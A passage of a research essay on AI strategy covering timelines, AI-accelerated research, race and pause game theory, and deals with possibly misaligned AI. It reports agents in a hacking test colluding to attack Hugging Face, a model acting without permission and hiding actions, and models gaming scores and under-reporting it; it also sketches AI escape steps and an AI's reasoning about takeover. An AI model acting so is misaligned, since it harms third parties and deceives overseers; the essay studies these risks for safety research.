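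The best scenario to plan for can depend on what a person has to offer. An experienced researcher who could start immediately might lower the risk by more than 1.5 times as many percentage points in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 scenario, which would be enough to favour planning for 2027. A donor with billions of dollars would struggle to spend it well by 2027, since new organisations need time to hire and train people. With more time, the donor could also pay for large numbers of AI workers. Forethought therefore thinks that funders have more leverage on somewhat longer timelines.

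Researchers still have to multiply leverage by probability. Suppose a researcher thinks the future is worth 1.4 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and that she could lower takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario but only 1 point in the 2035 one. Her leverage is 1.5 in the 2027 scenario and 1.4 in the 2035 one. If she thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, it matters almost twice as much to her decision, despite its slightly lower leverage.

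It may not be necessary to choose between work aimed at short timelines and work aimed at long ones. A commenter on *Broad timelines* expected work aimed at short timelines to remain mostly useful if timelines turned out to be longer, but thought this was less true of work aimed at long timelines if they turned out to be short. For example, later researchers could improve a plan for using today's safety techniques in an emergency, but a programme that introduces high-school students to AI safety would achieve little by the end of 2027. The programme still can't wait until everyone is sure that timelines are long, because students who could have been experienced researchers by 2035 would only be starting out then.

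## Open questions about the first stages of the transition

Weaker AI systems will probably change the world before AI research is fully automated, whether that happens in 2027 or in 2045, and people will have to respond without much AI help on strategy. Four questions about this period matter for large decisions. Which effects of AI come first? How much does AI speed up AI research? Can people change the order of events? What could misaligned AI do before it becomes superintelligent?

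### Which large effects come first

AI could put millions of people out of work, give a few generals control of an entire army, or speed up medical research. It could also have large *epistemic* effects, which means effects on how people find information and decide what to believe. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* argues that the order matters because early effects change who has power, what tools people have and how they think about AI. The article compares three hypothetical paths:

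| Path | The world when AI becomes about as capable as people | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Much like today's, with the same institutions | Automated safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | Richer and less stable, with many people out of work and governments struggling to keep up | Good uses for huge amounts of AI labour, and plans in case governments fall behind private groups |
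| Epistemics first | AI helps people to understand their situation and to coordinate, or else misleads them | Ambitious plans for cooperation, and defences against deceptive AI assistants |

A funder would make different grants depending on which path the transition takes. For example, a plan that needs an ambitious law has little chance if an intelligence explosion begins before most politicians have thought about AI, but it might be quite realistic if millions of voters have already lost their jobs.

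Many people plan mainly for the silent path. Forethought considers two reasons for this and finds neither very convincing. The first is that AI might improve too fast for other uses to spread, and the second is that people who are worried now might have unusual influence in a world where few others had noticed the danger. But technology rarely advances in large jumps, about a billion people already use chatbots every week, and the proposals for helping on the silent path often seem underwhelming, though Forethought admits that this last judgement is subjective. It also suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because a world like ours is easier to picture than one AI has already transformed.

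As of 2026, AI is doing a growing share of the work at AI companies, but its effects elsewhere are much smaller. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. This is some support for the silent path, though the survey covers only past effects and adoption can be sudden. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains where results are easy to check, as in software and mathematics. If they are right, AI might transform a mathematician's work long before a hospital manager's.

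About three years after ChatGPT's launch, Forethought wrote that people had paid much less explicit attention to the order of AI's effects than to timelines. Governments have some interest in the subject. Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 to help policymakers plan. Scenarios are useful for testing a policy against several futures, but planners also need to know the likely order of effects.

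A first study could choose ten effects and give each a threshold that anyone can check, such as a doubling of unemployment among recent graduates, or an army letting AI choose targets without human approval. For each of the 45 pairs, forecasters would then say which effect they expected first. This avoids much of the disagreement about timelines, since someone who expects powerful AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2040 can still agree about the order. The forecasters could use the factors Forethought lists, including the technology each effect requires, who is paying for it and how quickly people would adopt it.

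### How strongly AI speeds up AI research

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see researchers' growing use of AI as the beginning of an intelligence explosion, while others compare it to switching from paper to spreadsheets. A small speedup in research would be compatible with both views. The size of the speedup matters to governments because it determines how long they would have to react and whether they need the power to inspect or slow down automated research.

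A simple equation shows what "strength" means here. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that when *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable system. A simplified version of Cunningham and colleagues' model is

speed of improvement in *A* = *k* × *A*<sup>*e*</sup>

The constant *k* depends on the number of researchers and chips, which the model holds fixed. The exponent *e* is roughly the percentage by which improvement speeds up when *A* rises by 1%. Suppose *A* has just doubled in 12 months. If *e* is 0.5, the next two doublings take 17 and 24 months, so progress gradually slows. If *e* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *e* is 1.5, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months, and progress keeps accelerating without any more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*, and it requires an *e* greater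 than 1.

The exponent is the sum of two effects:

*e* = (effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of AI ability on research × effect of *A* on AI ability)

Past discoveries give researchers better tools but also use up the easy ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the net effect has been well below 1. If it were 0.4 in AI, the feedback from more capable AI would have to add more than 0.6 to bring the total above 1.

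Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research is to this condition. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimated that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points after February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

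The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They conclude that the acceleration was probably not self-sustaining over this period. But 9% is an average, and they think each point has recently been worth more, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15% threshold also assumes that doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of algorithms. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains why this matters once AI can do the work of top researchers. If twice the effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms, the same chips can run twice as many digital researchers, who can then double the quality again.

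In September 2026, 22 researchers argued that this feedback could radically accelerate AI progress. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes their paper, and a Chinese news report, 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, gives figures from the full text. The paper cites central estimates that each doubling of research effort has produced 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of progress. If AI took over all the research and these returns lasted, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months.

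These returns would also change Cunningham and colleagues' result. If each doubling of effort produced 1.2 doublings of progress, their threshold would fall from 15% to about 13%. At 1.9 it would fall to about 8%, and a gain of 9% a point would already be enough. The futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas raising 9% to 15% would take a factor of only about 1.7. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

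AI companies publish the most direct evidence, but it is self-reported. OpenAI says its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Anthropic says that AI completed 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The share of work done by AI also doesn't measure how much research has sped up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people still had to do the other 74%, output would rise by at most about 35%.

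AI has done less well in independent tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on a graphics processor and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. The better result achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains, after an adjustment for slower training. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and finished with more than half of their budget for AI calls unspent.

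These tests covered one technique and two papers, and the Princeton reviewers knew that AI had written what they were judging. The results are good evidence that AI could not yet automate the whole of AI research, but much weaker evidence about when it will. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

An acceleration could also be brief. If training splits its computing power evenly between two processes and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency would at most double, even if that process needed no computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. And researchers may run short of chips for experiments. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats improvements in software, chip technology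 and chip production as separate feedback loops.

It may be difficult to tell from the speed of progress whether an acceleration is sustaining itself. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback can become strong enough to sustain acceleration before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be fast when feedback is weak. The paper adds that if companies share their improvements, the whole field can accelerate itself even if no single company could do so alone. A regulator who checked each company separately might miss this.

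AI companies hold the most useful missing data. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures on how much of these companies' research budgets goes to running AI researchers, and they want the companies to publish them. As a first study, one company could randomly assign some research teams the newest model and leave others with the previous one, then compare what they achieved in three months. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

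### Whether people can change the order of effects

The order of AI's effects depends partly on what people choose to build and adopt. Forethought thinks the silent path is unusually dangerous, because superintelligence would arrive before society had better ways to deal with it. If that path is likely but not inevitable, speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools for reasoning and coordination, could help. Donors and governments then have to decide whether to fund such tools now or leave them to the market.

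With better forecasts, a minister might learn that a new export ban would probably make a rival speed up its AI programme. A forecasting tool could be valuable even if few people used it directly. Most people never look at satellite data but benefit from it through weather forecasts, and journalists could similarly pass on AI forecasts to the public.

Verification tools would help countries check that others were keeping an agreement. GovAI's paper calls for governments to develop these tools before they need them, so that countries can agree to pace AI progress without fear of falling behind. Negotiation tools could help countries reach such an agreement. An AI mediator could search through thousands of possible deals for one that both sides prefer to a race, perhaps without revealing either side's private limits to the other.

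Better coordination tools could also help people with bad aims. Two companies that secretly fix prices each worry that the other will cheat, and a verification tool could reassure them both. It could do the same for officers planning a coup. *Which questions can't we punt?* lists as an open question how people can get the benefits of better coordination without making collusion easier. A commenter on Forethought's article had a similar worry about AI agents that make deals on people's behalf. The agents might collude or commit fraud while humans lost track of what they were doing, but they might also make it much easier to negotiate over problems like pollution.

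Some designs may help honest users more than colluders. For example, a tool that recorded every deal in a public register would be much more useful to two governments with a treaty than to two companies fixing prices, because the companies have to keep their deal secret and the governments usually don't. But diplomats sometimes need secrecy for good reasons, and someone could copy the software and remove the register.

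There are other doubts about paying for these tools. Companies already have commercial reasons to build good AI forecasters and negotiators, so public money might bring the tools forward by only a few months. AI that reasons well about politics might also be good at AI research, so building it could bring superintelligence sooner. And if people come to rely on a tool that misleads them, they may be worse off than without it.

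Forethought and Vaintrob et al. argue for studying these tools, but they don't measure how much the tools would help honest groups or colluding ones. A small experiment could measure this by having groups of three experienced negotiators bargain over a simulated agreement, with an AI mediator in half of the groups. In one version, all three negotiators could gain by agreeing. In the other, two of them could gain by secretly cheating the third. If the mediator raised the rate of honest agreements by 20 percentage points and the rate of cheating by 2, it would be a good candidate for funding. If it raised both by 20, the designers could try again with a public register. People would behave differently when more was at stake, but the experiment could show which designs were worth testing further.

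### What misaligned AI could do before superintelligence

Vaintrob and her co-authors point out that arguments about AI takeover often concern superintelligence. AI companies also have to decide how tightly to confine their current systems and how far to trust them with safety research. Both decisions depend on what misaligned AI could do at lower levels of ability.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

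OpenAI later dropped its plan to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, the Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망* that OpenAI did so because the model failed to tell users about things it had done, carried on with tasks without permission and accessed outside services without authorisation. This is a press account of a company's internal tests, so it is weaker evidence than METR's investigation.

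Owen and Bye also found misleading behaviour in their test of AI research. When the models could not improve the training technique, they repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. One model wrote in its notes that the runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained system). Its report mentioned these runs only in passing, and the other model's report left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell to what extent this was deliberate cheating.

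These cases suggest that AI can do serious damage in pursuit of an aim much smaller than power, such as a better score, though none is clear evidence of an AI seeking power for its own sake. If a company let systems like these test the safety of their successors, those systems might report that a dangerous model was safe simply because that was the easiest way to finish the task, and many copies could make the same mistake at once.

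The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, which makes their behaviour less surprising than it would be from an office assistant. That is also a reason not to read too much into the attack. But people can only count the incidents they notice, so the count would leave out any in which a system hid its actions well.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by government researchers at the AI Security Institute, draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. Such tests help show what AI systems can do, but it is much harder to estimate the probability of lasting harm from a list of abilities and incidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts do not agree on the best method for modelling AI risks. Engineers can usually specify in advance how a nuclear reactor might fail,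 but general-purpose AI can fail in far more ways. The paper itself covers only some kinds of loss of control.

A first study could use a *fault tree*, which starts with one bad outcome and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. Engineers used this method in a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Here the outcome might be that an AI system runs for 30 days on computers its developer can't find. The system would have to escape its test environment, copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid detection. If each step had a 30% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the total probability would be 0.8%. If experts raised their estimate of the chance of escape to 90% because of recent incidents, the total would rise to 2.4%.

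These totals could be far too low, as a critic said of Carlsmith's estimate. The researchers would need to ask whether a system that can complete one step could probably complete the rest, and whether many agents working together would make each step easier. Even with a rough tree, they could see which step would be easiest to block.

### Which question needs more work

By October 2026, many researchers were studying how strongly AI speeds up AI research. Nine economists and other researchers had modelled the feedback, 22 well-known scientists had written about its consequences, and companies were publishing measurements. Another model of this feedback would add little without better data, so someone who could persuade a company to share its spending figures or run an experiment would contribute much more.

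Early misalignment is also getting more attention, since the companies, METR and the AI Security Institute all test for dangerous behaviour. They have mostly not explained how such behaviour could lead to permanent harm, and a small group that understood both security and risk modelling could work on that. The order of early effects is the least studied of the three subjects. Forecasters already have suitable methods, so a first study would be fairly easy to organise.

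Of the four questions, the most under-researched is probably whether people can improve the order, and especially whether coordination tools would help honest groups more than colluding ones. Forethought and Vaintrob et al. have explained why it matters, but funding these tools could do harm if they mostly helped colluders. Existing economic research on cartels would be a good starting point because it may contain part of the answer.

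## Open questions about racing, pausing and cooperating

Better coordination tools would especially help AI developers who would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. Without that trust, each developer faces what Karnofsky and Muehlhauser call the *AI deployment problem*. *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* defines it as the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to deploying their own.

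Karnofsky imagines a company that is almost certain it could build a "virtual scientist" within three months by enlarging one of its systems. It would need at least another year to be confident of aligning the system, and it has little idea whether other companies are equally close. It could go ahead and hope for the best, propose a joint slowdown to its rivals, or ask its government for help. None of these is easy. For instance, to convince rivals that the danger is real, the company might have to show them what it can build, which might make them hurry.

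Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, compares AI development to a race in which running too fast can set off a mine big enough to endanger everyone, while running too slowly lets someone less careful take the lead. He therefore wants careful developers to stay strong enough, collectively, to contain the careless ones, rather than simply stop.

### Why the difficulty of alignment matters so much

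Suppose that if the company waits a year, there is a 30% chance that a rival deploys first, with a system as risky as the company's is today. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what the extra year of safety work would achieve:

| Difficulty of alignment | Risk of catastrophe if the company deploys now | Risk of its system after another year's work | Overall risk if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
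| Easy | 1% | 0.5% | 0.65% |
| Hard | 20% | 2% | 7.4% |
| Very hard | 60% | 55% | 56.5% |

In the easy case, waiting a year would reduce the danger by about a third of a percentage point, and the company would risk losing its lead. If it strongly distrusts its rival, it might reasonably go ahead. In the hard case, waiting removes most of the danger. In the very hard case, waiting a year is almost useless, and the company should look for a way to stop everyone for much longer.

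Karnofsky thinks funders' priorities should depend on how hard alignment is. Good arguments that it is very hard would justify spending a great deal on persuading people to coordinate, while good arguments that it is fairly easy would justify speeding up the countries and companies most likely to use AI wisely. A funder who is wrong about the difficulty could pay for the opposite of what is needed. Even if alignment were easy enough that safety took only 10% more effort, some developers might not bother.

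To find an experiment that would shift estimates of how hard AI alignment is, Karnofsky suggests starting with a bad experiment and improving it. For example, researchers could train a model to give answers that hurried raters consider helpful, honest and harmless, then check whether more careful raters agree. If they do, that is some evidence that the training produced honesty and not just skill at fooling hurried raters. But a model might satisfy the careful raters and still behave differently once it had the power to ignore them.

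*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives an example of evidence changing a risk estimate. Its author once put a 5–10% probability on the threat of a model trained only to predict text becoming an agent with aims of its own. Models have since grown much larger without this happening, and the author now puts the probability at 1–5%. This made little difference to the author's overall view, because they never expected most of the difficulty to come from this threat.

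A more informative experiment would test the point on which optimists and pessimists disagree. One team could train hidden aims into models of several sizes, and another could have a month to find and remove them. If the second team succeeded with nine of ten small models but only three of ten large ones, alignment would look harder than if it did equally well with both. Optimists and pessimists should say beforehand how much each result would change their estimates, so that neither can explain the result away afterwards. Hidden aims that researchers insert may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, so success would be weaker evidence than failure.

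Good tests could also change which company ought to go first. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* describes a firm with a 10% chance of building aligned AI and a rival with a 4% chance. If the first firm has a test that aligned systems always pass and misaligned systems pass 10% of the time, its system has an 81% chance of failing. After a failure, the firm knows its system is misaligned, so it should prefer its rival's 4% chance to deploying its own system. It would be much better if neither firm deployed a system with such poor odds.

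### Five courses of action

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four courses the world might take and rates the risks of each. The table adds a fifth, an international project, without a rating.

| Course | Main attraction | Main difficulty | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race led by one country | One government can impose safeguards | Provokes an arms race | High | Low | High | High |
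| International project | Members share the benefits | Members must agree on who controls the AI | – | – | – | – |
| Threat of sabotage | Slower progress with little cooperation | Could escalate | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Light regulation | Fast economic benefits | Companies race and dangerous abilities spread | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Halt | Time for careful development | Hard to set up, and delays the benefits | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

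The ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt. Someone who thought alignment was easy would disagree with the "high" ratings for loss of control and might then see a race or light regulation as much less dangerous.

A national project has to stay ahead, keep its technology from terrorists, and avoid both war and building misaligned AI. It then has to turn its better AI into a decisive advantage over other countries without its own leaders using that AI to seize power. An international project would reduce the fear of losing the race, since its members would own the result together. But they would have to settle how to vote, what to do about developers outside the project, and how to stop a member from leaving to build its own system with what it had learned.

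Hendrycks and colleagues propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which countries would deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that got too close to superintelligence. Barnett and Scher point out that projects would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government that wrongly believed a rival was training a superintelligence might then start a war. They also expect the threat to weaken as better algorithms let developers manage without huge data centres, so sabotage would at best delay superintelligence.

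Light regulation is roughly the status quo. Barnett and Scher doubt it can last, because governments will want more control once AI becomes important to their armed forces. They are also pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, since biological weapons, for example, seem much easier to make than to defend against.

One proposal is for governments to build an "Off Switch" before anyone needs it, with the laws, institutions and technical tools to stop dangerous AI development around the world. It could have several settings, and a government could begin with one that applies only within its own borders. A halt might begin in response to an emergency, such as an AI copying itself out of its developer's computers. A pause of months or years would follow, while countries prepared a moratorium that could last decades.

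People who oppose a halt today could still support building the ability to impose one later, as a precaution. But they might fear that governments would use it too readily, or that someone would use it to seize power. Countries have agreed to ban biological weapons and phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, but these are weak precedents because countries gave up much less than they would by giving up advanced AI.

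### When it is rational to race towards a shared disaster

It seems natural to expect a sufficiently terrible risk to make everyone careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. The argument uses a game between two countries that could each deploy advanced AI. If the AI is aligned, the first to deploy it gets a prize worth *V* and the other gets nothing. If it is misaligned, both suffer a loss of *D*, whoever deployed it. With *p* as the probability that the AI is aligned and *I* as the cost of deploying it, the expected payoffs are

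deploying first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. The country does better by going first whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *p* is 80%, *V* is 20 and *I* is 1. The table gives a country's expected payoff for three sizes of catastrophe.

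| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 200 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −5 | −25 | −185 |
| Its rival deploys first | −20 | −40 | −200 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going first always leaves a country 15 better off than letting its rival go first, even though both countries would be better off if nobody deployed. When *D* is 100, a country prefers to go first if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deployment is worth the risk to that country only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because only the upper limit rises. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

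The result depends on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy. If the rival might also wait and *D* is 100, a country does better by going first only if it thinks the rival is more than 25% likely to deploy. That threshold rises to 62.5% when *D* is 200 and to 92.5% when *D* is 1,000. So a worse catastrophe gives countries more reason to wait, unless they are sure their rival will deploy anyway.

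Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can settle on safe development if the harm from misalignment would outweigh the benefit of going first. Their model describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas Tan's describes a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to continue. The important practical questions are therefore how likely a rival is to go ahead and how anyone could find out.

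Concern about safety can intensify a race. Suppose a company thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70% chance. When *D* is 100, the company would rather deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. It would expect to lose 21 by deploying first and 30 by letting the rival do so. If both companies believe their own AI is safer, at least one of them is wrong, and both will hurry to deploy.

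One remedy Tan considers is for a regulator to require a large deposit, which a developer would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to make the developer fully account for the harm to both sides, and nobody could pay that if *D* is the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help a little. Another remedy is for the countries to agree to share the prize. With *D* at 100, the loser would have to get about 49% of the prize, close to what an equal partner in an international project would receive.

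The third remedy is verification, which lets a country see how close its rival is to success. A country that sees its rival is years away has time to be careful, but one that sees its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore thinks verification works best alongside an agreement to share the prize.

### The arguments against racing and for keeping a lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in a country's own interest, even if its leaders care nothing for anyone else. They begin with payoffs that many supporters of racing would accept, and then change two of them:

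| A country's own choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, reduced to 3 | 2, reduced to 1 |

With the original numbers, racing is better for a country whatever its rival does. The revised numbers give a lower payoff when both countries race, because a race makes several kinds of disaster more likely. For example, AI might help a country find its enemy's nuclear submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. A race also leaves too little time for laws and treaties. And if AI progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more dangerous one replaces it.

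Racing alone is less attractive because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. A rival slightly behind could still defend itself, steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion could produce a much larger lead, but it would also make it harder for the leader to control its AI.

These changes weaken the case for racing but do not overturn it. With the new numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, and they also rely on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival has an 80% chance of racing when the country races, racing is worth 1.4 on average, and holding back is worth more only if it lowers the rival's chance of racing below about 53%.

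Cooperation might also bring benefits such as shared safety research. If these raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be better whenever the rival was more likely than not to do the same.

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think a race between countries had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were giving away many leading models. They also cited work by Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no good evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. If they were right, an American crash programme might have started the race it was meant to win. But this evidence is mostly about governments, and companies can race each other without government involvement.

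The best argument for keeping a lead is that a country that is ahead can slow down without losing first place. A country with a 12-month lead could spend nine months on safety and still be first, which would be impossible with a two-month lead. Even Barnett and Scher, who oppose a race, think America could pause alone for a while if it were far enough ahead, and use the time to negotiate a wider agreement. If its lead were small, it would have to bring China in from the start. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that an authoritarian country with a decisive advantage might never give it up.

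I find this argument strong, but it works only if the leader actually uses its lead to slow down.

A government that has spent years trying to stay ahead may find it hard to stop, and its leaders may be tempted to use the advantage against rivals or their own citizens. A government can also protect its lead without speeding up, for example by guarding models against theft. Barnett and Scher ask which measures would concentrate AI development in America without adding much risk. Another useful question is how a leading government could commit in advance to using its lead to work on safety, in a way its rivals would believe.

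### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This policy follows the logic of the race model.

By the summer, companies were pausing some of their training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In late September OpenAI went further and paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The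 Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Tan predicts that such "warning shots", disasters well short of extinction, will not stop a race. The pauses show that warning shots can at least interrupt one. But these were short pauses by individual companies, and a company that pauses for a few weeks may not expect to lose its place in the race. A company holding back for a year while a rival released something better would be stronger evidence against Tan's prediction.

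Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to match this commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

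Governments have done less to slow AI down. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

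Axios reported in September that America and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could make each side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds or let them check each other's claims.

### What a pause would need

The most neglected questions about a pause are how to check that everyone has slowed down, when to start again and what to do in the meantime.

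Verification would probably rely on computer chips, because training advanced AI takes many of them and only a few companies make them. But the number needed keeps falling. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, a system that takes 32,000 chips to train today will take 1,000 in five years. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller data centres, many of them doing harmless work. Barnett and Scher also ask how to monitor chips inside secret military sites, and what further checks could follow if the first ones suggested cheating.

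A country could test at home whether the powers that a treaty might allow are enough to detect an unauthorised training run. One team would hide a run among the country's data centres, and another would try to find it using only those powers. If the second team failed even with the full cooperation of its own government, an international agreement on the same terms would have little chance of detecting hidden runs.

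Governments would also need to know when to stop. Suppose one in 100 advanced systems is dangerous enough to justify a halt, and a test detects 95% of the dangerous ones but also gives a false alarm for 5% of the safe ones. About five of every six alarms would then be false. After several disruptive false alarms, a government might ignore a real one. A milder response to the first alarm, such as a week's pause while a second group runs a different test, would make this less likely.

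Deciding when to resume may be even harder. OpenAI's condition depends on its own confidence. Barnett and Scher would wait until the field is justifiably confident that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. An outsider can't tell from either condition what evidence would be enough. A researcher could draft a more specific rule, such as allowing the next increase in training only after independent auditors had found 19 of 20 hidden aims in test models. Experts would argue about the number, but it would be better to have that argument before a pause, when nobody yet knows which company a strict rule would hurt most.

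Gaining time helps little if nobody uses it well. *Can we safely automate alignment research* warns that even with AI systems capable of doing safety research, developers might not give it enough time, computing power, money and staff. The rules of a pause also affect how much safety work gets done. A ban on training larger models would still let researchers use existing ones for safety work, whereas a pause as broad as OpenAI's in September would stop much of that work too. Chip factories would keep running during a pause, so if the world's stock of chips doubled every year, developers would come out of a two-year pause with four times as much computing power and could make up some of the lost time very quickly.

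Barnett and Scher ask what research a national project should have ready for AI systems once those systems can do safety research. A list of such research would also be useful in any pause. Someone could start the list now by asking safety researchers what they would do with six months, a thousand capable AI assistants and no new models to worry about, and what they would need to prepare beforehand.

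### Deals with AI systems

Companies may keep using AI systems whose aims they don't fully know, with or without a pause. Some researchers have therefore suggested offering deals to systems that might be misaligned. Such a system might try to escape because it expects its developer to retrain or delete it if anyone discovers its aims. The developer could promise it something it wants, such as computing power to use later for a harmless purpose, if it reveals its aims or does honest safety research.

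Suppose an AI system values complete control of the future at 100 and failure at 0, and thinks an attempt to seize control has a 10% chance of success. The attempt is then worth 10 to the system, so a guaranteed payment worth 15 would be better. People would gain too, since they would avoid a 10% chance of disaster and learn that their training had failed.

But the offer only works if the system believes the promise. If it thought there was only a 50% chance of payment, the offer would be worth 7.5 and it would do better to rebel. In this example, it would have to think payment was more than two-thirds likely to accept. The system has good reasons to doubt the promise. Developers often put models in invented situations to test them, so an offer might be another test. The system also can't sue a company that breaks its word, and the people who made the promise may have left by the time payment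 is due.

A company could make its promises to an AI system easier to believe by publishing specific wording for them, never using that wording in tests, and always keeping promises that use it. It could also put money in a trust, with independent trustees who decide when the system has earned it. Because a system might invent a confession to get the reward, the company could pay only for information it can check, such as a hidden flaw in its security, though this would rule out some of the most valuable confessions.

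Today's AI systems may not have stable enough aims for a deal with them to mean much, while a system that was sure of winning would not need one. Deals are most useful somewhere in between, and nobody knows how long that period will last. Vaintrob and her co-authors would leave most of the details until later. But a reputation for keeping promises takes time to build, so companies may have to start building one before they know whether they will need it.

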